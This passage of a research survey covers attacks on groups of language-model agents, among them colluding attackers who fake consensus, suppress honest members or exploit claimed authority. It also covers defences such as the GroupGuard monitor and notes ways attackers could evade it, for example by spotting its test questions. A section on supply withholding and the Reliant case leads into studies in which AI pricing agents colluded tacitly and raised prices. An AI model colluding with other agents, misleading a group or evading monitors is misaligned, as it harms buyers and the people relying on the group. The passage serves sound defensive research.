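The instructions may have made the attackers' task easier. One line told the honest agents that all agents had to propose the same number, while another required this only of the honest ones. An agent that followed the stricter line would have voted to continue as long as one attacker held out. With only 25 runs, a success rate of 50 percent also has a margin of error of about 18 points either way, which is small enough to detect a collapse but too large to measure the effect of each extra attacker. Berdoz and colleagues tested only one attack strategy and two fairly small models from the same family.

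### Colluders who push a wrong answer

Attackers were more successful at spreading falsehoods in *GroupGuard* (Tao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Five agents with fixed roles, two of them colluding attackers, discussed each question for up to three rounds. One of the five, the decision-maker, then gave the group's answer. The experiment tested three models on 100 questions from each of five datasets covering general knowledge, arithmetic and programming.

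The two attackers followed one of three strategies. In false consensus, they endorse each other's claims so that the other agents think agreement has already formed. In targeted suppression, they keep attacking the credibility of one honest agent. In group exclusion, they support each other and reject whatever any outsider proposes. For comparison, two attackers worked separately, either stating false facts with confidence or behaving disruptively. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers the group gave, averaged over the five datasets.

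| Attack | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate attackers, false facts | 31.6 | 32.4 | 47.4 |
| Separate attackers, disruptive behaviour | 28.0 | 32.8 | 26.8 |
| False consensus | 46.4 | 52.0 | 53.6 |
| Targeted suppression | 42.8 | 50.6 | 47.8 |
| Group exclusion | 43.8 | 43.8 | 54.4 |

On the first two models, coordination added 11 to 19 percentage points over the more successful kind of separate attack. On Qwen3-235B, it added at most 7 points, and targeted suppression added almost nothing.

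Both conditions had the same number of attackers, but the colluders all pushed the same wrong answer, while the separate attackers had no common target. Two agents that back the same wrong answer may well be more convincing than two that contradict each other, even if neither endorses the other or attacks a critic. Isolating the effect of the social tactics would have required a third condition, in which the attackers pushed the same wrong answer but did not know about each other.

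The table also has no row for groups without attackers, so some of the errors may be ordinary mistakes. DeepSeek probably made few of these, because the group's accuracy rose to 94.2 percent when the researchers cut off the attackers' messages in the false-consensus test. They describe this as close to its original level.

A greater worry is that the results vary between tables. An appendix reports the DeepSeek experiment again for different communication networks. When every agent can message every other, as in the main experiment, the three strategies succeed 53.6, 57.2 and 56.2 percent of the time. These rates are 7 to 14 points higher than the main results, a difference about as large as the advantage attributed to collusion. In the less connected networks, the rates are between 43.6 and 48.2 percent. The experiment is good evidence that two attackers can mislead a group of five, but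 it gives only a rough estimate of how much they gain by colluding.

### Majorities and authorities

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* that a group can reach the same kind of wrong answer without any planted attackers. In one experiment, ten agents judged whether a news story was true. Seven searched quickly through popular outlets, where the false story was circulating widely, and three checked specialist sources that contained the correction. A summarising agent weighed their reports and issued a verdict. The verdict was wrong in six of ten runs, although the agent was not instructed to follow the majority.

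Following a seven-to-three majority is often sensible, especially for an agent with no evidence of its own. But here the seven agents had all drawn on the same kind of source, so their reports were closer to one piece of evidence than to seven. An attacker might have swayed the group without controlling any of its members, just by planting a story in the outlets that most of them read.

A second experiment by Huang and colleagues involved a faulty smartphone. Analysts who had read customer reviews wanted to slow the processor down, while engineers had found the actual fault, a software bug, and wanted to repair it. A moderator heard both sides and chose between the two remedies. The researchers varied which side had seven agents and which had three, and which remedy the moderator favoured at the start.

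When the majority backed the wrong remedy, a moderator that began with the right one had switched by the end of all four runs. When the majority backed the right remedy, a moderator that began with the wrong one switched in three of four runs. Training a moderator simply to resist majorities would therefore make it less likely to adopt a wrong remedy, but also less likely to correct its own mistakes.

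Authority had an even stronger effect. In a simulated clinic, five agents handled a patient's case one after another. The second agent recommended the treatment that followed medical guidelines, and the third, playing a biased senior doctor, recommended a worse one. The group chose the correct plan in all ten runs when the last two agents had no information about the third agent's status, but the wrong plan in all ten when their instructions described the third agent as highly experienced. This happened even though the same instructions warned that authorities can be mistaken.

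One of those last two agents was an auditor, but it was assigned only to check procedural matters such as allergies and doses, so it had little scope to reject a plan as medically inferior. The jump from zero errors to ten shows that an attacker who can edit a description of an agent's rank may not need a second attacker. The experiment covers a single scripted situation, however, so it does not measure how often agents would defer elsewhere.

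### Why the outcomes differ

The groups studied by Berdoz and colleagues deadlocked, while those studied by Tao and colleagues gave wrong answers. Much of the difference comes from the attackers' goals. In the number game, the attackers had instructions to prevent agreement and won if time ran out. In the question-answering experiment, they aimed to win support for a false answer or to discredit honest members, and they gained nothing from delay.

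The decision rules also made different failures possible. The number game could deadlock because it required every honest agent to hold exactly the same value and enough of them to notice. In the question-answering groups, a decision-maker answered after at most three rounds whatever the others thought, so they could not deadlock. The news and smartphone experiments had a similar arrangement.

The number game also accepted any honest agent's starting number as a valid result, so an attacker who persuaded the whole group to switch from one honest number to another had not corrupted the result. No evidence favoured one number over another, which left little room for false arguments. An exam question, by contrast, has a right answer, and an attacker succeeds by persuading the decision-maker to accept any other answer.

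The five suppliers could suffer either failure, depending on their rules. If all five had to accept the same forecast before anyone published it, an attacker could easily cause delay. If a coordinator had to publish a figure on the last day of the month, the attacker would do better to persuade the coordinator. Neither experiment involved real money or members with private commercial goals.

### Scoring answers before any discussion

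One defence is to collect the answers before the agents can influence one another. This may reduce accuracy only slightly, if at all. According to *Minority Sentinel* (2026), Choi and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between debate and independent answering when they controlled for how the answers were combined.

In Jo's leaderless system, the working agents do not communicate with one another before the evaluators score their answers. On 100 difficult exam questions, the system chose a correct answer 71 times, compared with 64 for a two-thirds vote and 50 for a simple majority vote on a leader's proposal.

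For both comparison figures, Jo assumed that the leader would propose the lowest-ranked answer that could still attract enough votes. With nine workers, that is the fourth-best answer under the two-thirds rule and the fifth-best under majority rule. A leader with a better answer would have done better, so the gap of 7 to 21 points describes an unfavourable case for voting.

Jo tested the system's resistance to attackers on only one question. With eight honest evaluators, the system still chose a correct answer when Jo added six dishonest ones, but it chose the attacker's answer when he added seven, though they were still a minority of the fifteen evaluators. A geometric median limits how far a minority can move a score, but a small movement can still change which answer ranks first.

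The attackers' answers in this test were also easy to recognise, because they contained inserted advertisements and altered numbers. Honest evaluators had trouble even with ordinary answers. In the example Jo reports in detail, a wrong answer received a combined score of 83.0, higher than two correct answers, which received 80.4 and 55.6. A well-written false answer would probably have needed fewer dishonest evaluators to win.

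### Finding colluders in the conversation

Where agents do need to talk, a monitor can look for alliances among them. In the GroupGuard defence, an auditing agent labels each message as support, questioning or information, and records who directed it at whom. To find a false consensus, it looks for a close-knit subgroup and calculates a suspicion score:

suspicion = 0.5 × loyalty + 0.5 × aggression

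Loyalty is the average strength of support between members of the subgroup, and aggression is the average strength of their questioning of outsiders. Suppose two of five agents endorse each other once, and each questions two of the other three once. Their loyalty is 1, their aggression is 4/6, and their suspicion score is about 0.83. Two honest agents who have found the right answer and defend it against three mistaken colleagues could receive the same score.

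The system therefore gives agents it suspects a further test of multiple-choice questions about conflicts at work. An agent might have to choose between accepting a colleague's criticism and rallying allies against it. If its answers mark it as malicious, the system permanently blocks its messages to the others. Under false consensus, this test raised detection accuracy on DeepSeek from 63.4 to 83.2 percent.

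GroupGuard's average detection accuracy ranged from 71.2 to 88.0 percent across the three models and three strategies. G-safeguard, an earlier detector, was within 2.5 points of it in every case and slightly more accurate in one. GroupGuard's main advantage is that it needs no labelled training examples.

Between about 10 and 29 percent of the agents that GroupGuard identified as attackers were innocent, depending on the dataset and the attack. Permanently silencing an honest agent is a serious loss in a group with only three of them, particularly if that agent was the dissenter with the right answer.

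Tao and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could adapt, for example by imitating harmless patterns of conversation. An attacker that recognised the workplace questions as a test could also choose the polite answers. The evidence that the method works in larger groups is also questionable, because the accuracies listed for defended groups of 20 agents (83.2, 85.4 and 88.0 percent) are identical to DeepSeek's average detection rates in groups of five. Group accuracy and detection accuracy are different measures, so one set may be a copying error.

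Attackers who write well are harder to catch for a monitor that reads messages one at a time. In *Persuasion from Within*, filtering the messages an agent received did not stop the trained insider. Adversarial training, in which the honest agents trained on debates with an earlier version of the insider, worked much better. Their accuracy was then 71.3 percent without an attack and 68.8 percent under attack. Against a different insider, they scored 68.1 percent, compared with 42.8 percent for agents without this training. Both insiders come from the same study, however, and an attacker that argues in another style might still persuade them.

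### Letting each agent judge what it hears

Honest agents can also filter the discussion themselves. In the DeGroot example, if each ignored the lowest estimate in every round, the attacker's 55 would never enter the average and all four would stay at 100. Lee and colleagues' scoring method adapts a classical filter of this kind to written answers. Each agent then revises its own answer using the ones it kept.

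It matters who supplies the score. An earlier method, CP-WBFT, relies on the confidence each agent reports in its own answer. Lee and colleagues gave the attackers wrong or weak answers with a claimed confidence of 100 percent. Under CP-WBFT, the accuracy of the four GPT-5 agents in a fully connected group fell from 85 to 17 percent on 30 common-sense questions. When receivers scored the answers instead, the four agents' accuracy went from 83 to 82 percent.

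Most of the experiments on swayed groups use small or older models, but Lee and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI frontier model of 2026. Four honest agents running on this model worked with three attackers on problems from HMMT-25, a student mathematics competition. The honest agents solved every problem before communicating, but afterwards their accuracy fell to 10 percent under CP-WBFT and to 93 percent with receiver-side scoring.

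The fall to 10 percent is due more to the rule than to the model's gullibility, because CP-WBFT favours the answer submitted with the highest stated confidence. This lets attackers set their own weight, which a stronger model does not prevent. The comparison also favours the new method, because the attack targets the old method's weak point. The attackers replayed stored answers from weaker models and did not try to argue other agents out of correct solutions, so receiver-side scoring has not been tested against an opponent like the trained insider.

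The filter also requires a well-connected network, since an agent with too few neighbours may discard everything it receives. It also takes many more model calls. Each agent calls its language model once at the start and twice in each round, so seven agents exchanging messages for six rounds make 91 calls, compared with seven if each answers once.

Above all, receivers must be able to recognise a good answer. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents could solve all the competition problems alone, so they were well placed to judge other solutions. But if a rival claims to have 55,000 units in stock, a supplier's agent can't work out the true number by reasoning. Without delivery records or an independent audit, it can only judge whether the claim is plausible, and a careful attacker will choose a plausible number.

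## How withholding supply raises prices

A supplier that understates its stock profits only if buyers pay more as a result. Economists usually study this with Cournot competition, a market model in which sellers choose quantities and the total quantity determines the price. The model shows why sellers gain by jointly holding goods back, why each is tempted to cheat on the others, and what can stop them from cheating.

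### Two sellers and one price

Suppose two firms, A and B, sell the same component. The price is 130 minus their total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. If A makes *a* units and B makes *b*, A's profit is

*a* × (130 − *a* − *b* − 10) = *a* × (120 − *a* − *b*)

A's profit is zero when *a* is 0 and when *a* is 120 − *b*, and it peaks halfway between, at (120 − *b*)/2. That quantity is A's best reply to B, and B's best reply to A has the same form. Each firm's output is the best reply to the other's only when both make 40 units. The price is then 50, and each firm earns 40 on each of its 40 units, or 1,600 in total. This is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone.

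The firms can earn more by acting together. Their joint profit on a total output of *Q* is *Q* × (120 − *Q*), which is highest when *Q* is 60. If each makes 30 units, the price is 70 and each earns 30 × 60 = 1,800. Prices and profits above those of the one-round Nash equilibrium are called supracompetitive.

Neither firm would do this alone. If A cut its output to 30 while B stayed at 40, the price would rise to 60, but A's profit would fall to 1,500 and B's would rise to 2,000. Only A would lose sales, while B would get much of the benefit of the higher price.

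Buyers' surplus is the difference between the most buyers would have paid and what they pay. In this market it equals half the square of total output.

| | Each firm acts alone | Firms restrict output together |
|---|---|---|
| Output per firm | 40 | 30 |
| Price | 50 | 70 |
| Profit per firm | 1,600 | 1,800 |
| Buyers' surplus | 3,200 | 1,800 |
| Total welfare | 6,400 | 5,400 |

Buyers lose 1,400. They pay the sellers an extra 20 on each of the 60 units they still buy, which accounts for 1,200. The other 200 is the benefit they would have had from the 20 units the firms no longer make. The sellers also give up a margin of 40 on each of those 20 units, or 800, so their net gain is 400. The remaining 1,000 of the buyers' loss benefits nobody.

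### The temptation to cheat

If B keeps its output at 30, A's best reply is to produce 45. The price then falls to 55, A earns 45 × 45 = 2,025, and B earns 1,350. In a market that opened only once, both firms would expect this, and neither would hold its output at 30.

Firms that compete repeatedly can punish cheating. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a course chapter on implicit cartels, analyses a trigger strategy in which every firm restricts its output until one cheats, after which they all produce the Nash quantity permanently. The firms don't need to communicate to do this, so the collusion can be tacit.

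Whether the threat is strong enough depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. It is lower when interest rates are high or when the market may close before the next round. A firm that keeps to the restriction earns 1,800 in every round, worth 1,800/(1 − δ) today. A firm that cheats earns 2,025 once and 1,600 in every later round, worth 2,025 + 1,600δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives the condition for staying honest:

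1,800 ≥ 2,025 × (1 − δ) + 1,600 × δ

This simplifies to δ ≥ 225/425 = 9/17, or about 0.53. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Networks Problem Set #9* (2022) gives the same threshold for a two-seller version of the game without production costs.

The condition is easy to meet. If the firms choose output every quarter and discount profits by 2 percent a quarter, δ is about 0.98. For software that resets a seller's output every hour, discounting would hardly matter. But the calculation assumes each firm sees at once what the other has produced. If cheating goes unnoticed for one extra round, the cheater collects 2,025 twice, and the threshold for δ rises to the square root of 9/17, or about 0.73.

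Firms need less patience to sustain restricted output when punishments are harsher. The same course chapter describes "carrot and stick" strategies, in which sellers briefly flood the market and then return to restricted output. Suppose that after any cheating both firms make 50 units for one round. The price drops to 30 and each earns 1,000. A cheater then gains 225 in one round and loses 800 in the next, so cheating is unprofitable if δ is at least 225/800, or about 0.28. A firm that skipped its part in the punishment could earn 1,225 by making 35 units while the other made 50. But that would bring another round of flooding, so it would again gain 225 now and lose 800 in the next round.

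### Why more sellers make it harder

The same reasoning works for any number of sellers, *n*. *Autocratic strategies in Cournot oligopoly game* (2025) states the general formula for the Nash equilibrium, which here gives each seller an output of 120/(*n* + 1) and a profit of 14,400/(*n* + 1)². If all the sellers restrict output together, they still make 60 units in total, and each earns 3,600/*n*. A seller that cheats does best by making 30(*n* + 1)/*n* units, which earns it the square of that number. The trigger strategy then holds if

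δ ≥ (*n* + 1)² / ((*n* + 1)² + 4*n*)

| Sellers | Profit each if all restrict | Profit from cheating once | Profit each after cooperation ends | Lowest δ that sustains restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,800 | 2,025 | 1,600 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 1,600 | 900 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 720 | 1,296 | 400 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 360 | 1,089 | 119 | 0.75 |

As the group grows, each member's share of the joint profit shrinks, but a cheater can still take a large part of the market. Cheating also lowers the price, which mostly hurts the other firms because they make most of the sales. It raises a firm's profit for the round by an eighth when there are two sellers and triples it when there are ten. The punishment also becomes more severe, but it can never cost a firm more than its whole share. Cheikbossian and Mahenc (2012) found that having more firms also makes cooperation harder to sustain under carrot-and-stick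 punishments, in a model where the cooperating firms face one outsider.

Impatience alone would rarely stop a large cartel. Under the formula, more than 190 sellers could restrict output indefinitely at a δ of 0.98. A more serious obstacle is that sellers often see only the market price, which also moves with demand. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) studies a market in which the price depends on the firms' average output and on random shocks to demand. When there are many firms, each with limited capacity, the effect of one firm's extra output on the price is hard to distinguish from a drop in demand. Collusion may then be impossible, because the firms cannot tell when to punish.

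The number of sellers is nevertheless a poor guide to where real cartels form. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018) point out that the patience condition is necessary for cooperation but does not ensure it, and that studies of known cartels show no reliable link between collusion and the number of firms. This may be because cartels that get caught differ from those that do not, or because larger groups have more to gain. In the example, joint restriction raises each firm's profit by 12.5 percent with two sellers and by 80 percent with five.

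### The forms withholding takes

Making fewer units is the simplest form of withholding. A firm can also idle capacity by shutting a production line or a whole plant. This is more conspicuous, but the firm can describe it as a repair, and it can still restart the idle capacity to punish a cheater by flooding the market. In the two-seller example, flooding the market requires each firm to make 50 units, so a firm that scrapped all capacity beyond the 30 units it makes under the restriction could no longer carry out that threat.

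A seller can also withhold goods by offering them at a price that nobody will pay. Electricity regulators call this economic withholding, as opposed to physical withholding, in which the seller makes no offer. Economic withholding would not show up in a record of quantities offered, so an investigator has to compare the asking price with the cost of production.

Sellers can divide products or regions among themselves. Suppose A and B both sell in two regions, each with the demand described above. If each leaves one region to the other, each makes 60 units in its remaining region and charges 70. Prices and profits are the same as if both had restricted output in both regions, but cheating is much easier to spot. If they shared both regions, B might not notice A making 33 units in one of them instead of 30, but once they divide the regions, a single sale by A in B's region breaks the arrangement.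 Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, treat this kind of specialisation as a sign of collusion in their experiments with AI sellers.

Whether a firm gains more by understating or overstating its stock depends on who believes the report, because buyers and rivals respond differently. Buyers who think that goods are scarce may agree to pay more, but a rival with spare capacity would respond to the same report by making more. If A convinced B that it would produce only 30 units, B would produce 45, and A could then earn no more than about 1,406. A would do better to exaggerate its planned output. If B believed that A was about to make 60 units, B would cut its own output to 30 without having agreed to anything, and A could make 45 and earn 2,025.

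Buyers can also take goods off the market, by hoarding them or by ordering more than they need.

### When one seller can do it alone

In the Cournot example, a firm that cuts output alone loses money because its rival keeps selling and buyers can do without some of the goods. But a single firm can profit from withholding supply if capacity is tight and buyers cannot wait.

Suppose buyers need exactly 100 units today and will pay any price up to a legal cap of 200. One seller has 30 units that cost 10 each, and its rivals can supply 90. If everyone offers all their units, there are 120 for sale, and competition sets a price of, say, 50. The seller sells all its units and earns 30 × 40 = 1,200. If it instead offers only 10 units, at the cap, the buyers have to take them. If the last unit accepted sets the price for every unit, the seller earns 10 × 190 = 1,900. The buyers still get their 100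 units, but they pay 20,000 instead of 5,000.

This works only because the rivals are 10 units short of what buyers need. If they had capacity for 100 units, they could have met the demand themselves. Buyers could also have refused the offer if they were able to delay buying 10 units until the next day.

A seller may accept a loss on its goods if it has also bet that the price will rise. In the two-seller example, A loses 100 by cutting its output from 40 to 30 while B stays at 40. But if A also holds contracts that pay it the rise in price on 50 units, it gains 500 when the price rises from 50 to 60. The UBS trader who profited from small movements in LIBOR had the same kind of motive.

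### Reliant's plant shutdowns in California

Reliant, a Texas energy company, owned five power plants in California in June 2000, when the state's electricity crisis was beginning. Its traders also held contracts that would gain value if electricity prices rose. On 19 June prices fell, and the contracts lost money. The traders responded by withholding power from the California Power Exchange, which auctioned electricity for delivery the next day.

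The most reliable account is the *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2003) from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity in the United States. For delivery on 21 and 22 June, Reliant sold an average of about 130 megawatts in the auction, and nothing in 25 of the 48 hours. On weekdays in the previous two weeks, it had offered an average of about 1,130 megawatts. It carried out "discretionary maintenance" on generating units it would normally have used. In recorded calls, one trader said "the prices were too low on the daily market so we shut down". FERC concluded that Reliant employees had intentionally withheld capacity to manipulate prices.

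The traders held back roughly 1,000 megawatts, less than 2 percent of the generating capacity located in California. Reliant's plants made up less than 7 percent of that capacity. FERC also found no supply shortage or declared emergency on the grid on those two days. Buyers could therefore replace the withheld power, but withdrawing offers from an auction can still raise the price because buyers have to accept more expensive offers. Reliant's long position also gave the traders a reason to want higher prices even if the company sold less electricity.

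The Department of Justice's *Reliant Energy Services, Inc. and Four of Its Officers Charged* (2004) announced that a grand jury had indicted Reliant's trading subsidiary and four of its officers in April 2004. The charges went further than FERC's findings. The Department said the defendants shut down four of the five plants to create the appearance of a shortage. Its *Indictment* alleges that Reliant withheld power in several ways at once, by submitting no offers for some of its power, pricing other offers so that nobody would accept them, and buying extra electricity in the market to meet its existing commitments, which left less for others. It also alleges that Reliant's staff gave the grid operator, brokers and other traders false information about maintenance and environmental limits.

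According to the same document, when sellers offered too little power, the grid operator had to buy more outside the regular market or risk blackouts. The prosecutors alleged that Reliant then sold it electricity at or near the price cap of $750 per megawatt-hour, and that buyers overpaid by as much as $32 million.

No court ruled on these allegations against the company. In 2007 the government agreed to dismiss the charges under a deferred prosecution agreement, according to Reliant Energy's *Form 8-K* (2007), a filing to investors. The subsidiary paid a $22.2 million penalty and received credit for the $13.8 million it had agreed to pay in its FERC settlement. In that settlement, Reliant neither admitted nor denied that it had affected prices, although its chief executive said in a Reliant Energy (2007) statement that the company accepted "full responsibility".

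The evidence for these two days is much stronger than the evidence that Reliant withheld power throughout the crisis. In October 2003, FERC announced that its investigators saw no need to look further into physical withholding by the company. Reliant later agreed to a $460 million settlement with California and other parties, which the California Attorney General announced in *Attorney General Lockyer Announces $460 Million Settlement with Reliant*. The settlement resolved claims that included withholding and manipulation of electricity and natural gas prices, so the sum is not a measure of how much power Reliant withheld.

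### What would the sellers have supplied?

To show that a shortage is artificial, an investigator needs to estimate what the sellers would have supplied without the withholding. FERC's staff based their estimate on Reliant's own earlier offers. For each hour, they averaged what the company had offered on weekdays in the previous two weeks and added the missing megawatts back into the auction at a price of zero. They then calculated how far the market price would have fallen and put the effect on buyers at $13.8 million, which FERC called a worst-case estimate.

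Southern California Edison, a utility that bought power in the market, thought this amount was too low. The Los Angeles Times' *Edison Decries Reliant Deal as Inadequate* (2003) reports that Edison calculated Reliant had earned at least $15.5 million. Edison argued that buyers had lost even more because the withholding also raised the price of electricity for later delivery. FERC's calculation covered only the day-ahead auction for the two days. The prosecutors' figure of $32 million was higher partly because it included the grid operator's purchases.

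The choice of benchmark also matters in the Cournot example. The colluding firms withhold 20 units compared with the Nash equilibrium, and 60 compared with a market in which competition pushes the price down to the cost of 10. The smaller figure measures the effect of the collusion, because the firms would have held back the other 40 units even without colluding.

Low output can also have an innocent cause. In the table below, the actual price is always 130 minus total output, but the firms' costs, capacity and expectations differ.

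| What happens | Cost per unit | Most each firm can make | Demand the firms expect | Output per firm | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary competition | 10 | No limit | 130 minus output | 40 | 50 |
| Collusion | 10 | No limit | 130 minus output | 30 | 70 |
| Expensive materials | 40 | No limit | 130 minus output | 30 | 70 |
| Plants under repair | 10 | 30 | 130 minus output | 30 | 70 |
| Demand underestimated | 10 | No limit | 100 minus output | 30 | 70 |

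Someone who sees only the output and the price could not tell the last four cases apart. Invoices would show the cost of materials, an inspection would show whether the plants could run, and the firms' forecasts from the time would show what demand they expected. Later sales figures can't replace those forecasts, because a firm that underestimated demand would also seem, in hindsight, to have passed up a profit.

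A useful test for collusion is whether each firm could have earned more in that round by selling more, given what it knew. A colluding firm could have earned 225 more by raising its output from 30 to 45. In the other three cases, the firm was already producing as much as it could or as much as seemed profitable. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) uses a similar test for simulated power sellers, because high profits alone do not prove collusion. It also checks whether rivals punish a seller that starts to compete.

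Risk makes the test harder to apply. A power company that sells its full capacity a day ahead may have to buy expensive replacement electricity if a generator fails, so it has a good reason to keep some in reserve. A component maker may hold stock for the same reason. Selling more would have raised expected profit only if the extra sales were worth more than this protection, and an outsider may find it hard to judge how much caution was reasonable.

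Maintenance raises a similar problem, because a company can do real work but time it to raise prices. FERC's settlement required Reliant to hire an independent engineering company to audit its California outages twice a year for two years. The engineers had to judge whether each outage was legitimate and lasted an appropriate time, and send their findings to FERC before Reliant could review them.

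## AI sellers that hold back output or keep prices high without being told to

Rival sellers can all earn more by holding back output, as long as each expects the others to punish any seller that produces more. Researchers have used simulations to test whether software will do this when told only to maximize profit. In most of these simulations the sellers choose prices rather than quantities, but the effect on buyers is similar because they still buy fewer units at a higher price.

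### Programs that learned to punish price cuts

Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used a simulated market that many later studies have copied. Two firms make similar products at a cost of 1 per unit and set their prices at the same time in every round. A firm that charges more than its rival loses many of its customers, but not all of them. If the prices are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of customers out of 100 who buy from firm 1 is

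100 × e^(4(2 − *p*₁)) / (e^(4(2 − *p*₁)) + e^(4(2 − *p*₂)) + 1)

The 1 at the end of the formula represents customers who buy from neither firm.

At the one-round Nash equilibrium, both firms charge about 1.47, and each sells 47 units and earns 22. Their joint profit is highest at a price of about 1.93, where each sells 36 units and earns 34. At that price, 27 customers buy nothing, up from 6. But as in the Cournot example, each firm has an incentive to cheat. If one stays at 1.93, the other can earn 41 by cutting its price to about 1.66, which leaves the first with 20.

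Each firm's price came from a Q-learning program, which starts with no knowledge of the market. The program keeps a table of estimates of how much profit each price will eventually bring, given what the firms charged in the last round. After every round, it revises the estimate for the price it has just used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next round)

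The number α sets how fast the program learns, and δ is the discount factor. The last term lets the estimate for a price cut come to include the rival's reaction. The program tries many prices at random at first and experiments less over time.

The programs settled on prices well above the Nash level without exchanging any messages. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other did the same, and both later returned to the high price. Tran and Yu (2026) repeated the experiment in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*. Their programs captured 86 percent of the extra profit available from collusion. In the round after a forced cut, the rival lowered its price by 1.3 times as much, and the program that had cut first lost money.

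A firm would struggle to train such a program on real customers, since the Q-learning programs in this replication needed millions of rounds. A language model can start setting prices straight away because it has learned a good deal about markets from its training text.

### Language models with an instruction to maximise profit

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 ran both firms in the same kind of market. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes the design in detail. In each round, each agent received both firms' prices for the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profit, and notes it had written to itself. The agents did not have the demand formula and could not contact each other.

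The researchers ran the market 21 times under each of two prompts, with 300 rounds per run. Both prompts told the agent to maximise long-run profit. The first also told it to avoid actions that undermine profitability. The second encouraged it to explore, including with aggressive prices, and mentioned that charging less than a competitor can increase sales. In the last 50 rounds, prices were above the Nash level under both prompts, but they were much higher under the first, where profits in many runs came close to the monopoly level.

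The agents often wrote in their notes that they wanted to avoid price wars. To test whether this worry affected their prices, the researchers rewound finished runs, replaced the notes with text that expressed it, and let the agents continue. The agents then set higher prices. This is good evidence that fear of a price war raises prices, but it does not show that rivals would actually retaliate, because an agent's fear can be mistaken.

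Garra repeated the pricing experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1. Under the first prompt, 76 percent of runs ended above the Nash price, but only about 5 percent ended above the monopoly price. Under the second prompt, the average price was below the Nash price. The wording of the prompt therefore affected prices in this model too, but prices were not high under both wordings, as they had been in the original experiment.

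Huang and colleagues also found that sellers can begin to collude tacitly without a channel for coordinating. They ran their market five times under each of three prompts, and sellers colluded in one run under the first prompt, none under the second and three under the third. These are too few runs to rank the prompts. Even if the second and third prompts had the same effect, all three collusive runs would fall under one or the other about one time in six. They also report that warnings against such behaviour often failed to prevent it when the market still rewarded it.

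### Firms that divide products between them

*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment closest to artificial scarcity. Two firms run by GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 agents chose how much to make of two products, and each firm could make one of them more cheaply than its rival. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), each firm withdrew from the product its rival could make more cheaply, although the agents could not communicate.

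A variation on the earlier Cournot example shows what firms gain from this. Suppose A makes product X for 10 per unit and product Y for 40, and B's costs are reversed. The price of each product is 130 minus its total output.

| | Firms compete in both products | Each makes only its cheap product |
|---|---|---|
| Output per firm, cheap product | 50 | 60 |
| Output per firm, expensive product | 20 | 0 |
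| Price of each product | 60 | 70 |
| Profit per firm | 2,900 | 3,600 |
| Buyers' surplus, per product | 2,450 | 1,800 |

Buyers get 60 units of each product instead of 70 and lose 650 on each. The sellers gain 700 per product, more than the buyers lose, because the lower-cost producer now makes every unit. Market division can therefore harm buyers even when it makes production more efficient.

This also makes the behaviour harder to interpret, since a firm has good reason to drop a product that is expensive for it to make. In the example, B gives up a profit by staying out of X, because it could make 15 units while A makes 60 and earn 225 in that round. If X cost B 70 or more per unit, however, B would have nothing to gain by making it and would leave X to A without any collusion. Specialisation is evidence of collusion only if it goes further than the cost difference alone would explain.

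Lee notes that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues later tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in the same kind of market, and found about as much collusion between models from different companies as between copies of the same model.

### More sellers, and less similar ones

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much collusion depends on the number of sellers and how similar they are in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. Their agents mostly ran on versions of DeepSeek-R1, an open model that reasons before it answers. The prompt set each agent's patience by specifying how far ahead to maximise profit.

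| Patient sellers | Rounds before collusion began | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 195 | 22% |
| 3 | 208 | 36% |
| 4 | 542 | 11% |
| 5 | Never within 1,000 | 3% |

Collusion took longer to form with more sellers, as expected from theory, but the price rose most with three. This may be because larger groups have more to gain from colluding, as in the Cournot example. In Lee's four-firm market, the Nash price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05, compared with about 1.47 and 1.93 for two firms.

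The two sellers would need 195 rounds to start colluding, which would take more than six months if they changed prices daily but only eight days if they changed them hourly.

Differences between two sellers usually weakened collusion. When one seller was patient and the other cared only about the near future, prices were 10 percent above the competitive level instead of 22 percent. When one had less access to its rival's past prices, they were 7 percent above it. A difference in model size had almost no effect. Prices were still 21 percent above the competitive level when one model had 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the other had 14 billion, with the larger model leading and the smaller one following. The researchers report that their main findings also held for GPT-5-mini.

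Keppo and colleagues conclude that pairing a language model with a Q-learning program disrupts collusion entirely. Prices never settled at a collusive level, but they still averaged 8 percent above the competitive level when the Q-learning program kept learning during the experiment. The average price matters more to buyers than its stability, and this 8 percent excess is slightly larger than that of the pair with unequal data, which the researchers classify as more collusive.

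Lee compared the cheapest models from different companies, with reasoning set as low as the settings allowed. In each run, four sellers competed for 200 rounds, and each of 11 combinations of models had 20 runs. The table shows some results from the last 50 rounds. The extra profit is the difference between the Nash and monopoly profits.

| Four sellers running | Average price | Share of extra profit captured | Runs in which prices settled |
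|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 79% | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 72% | 19 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 24% | 14 |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.62 | −15% | 0 |
| Two Claude, two Gemini | 2.08 | 92% | 20 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 5 |

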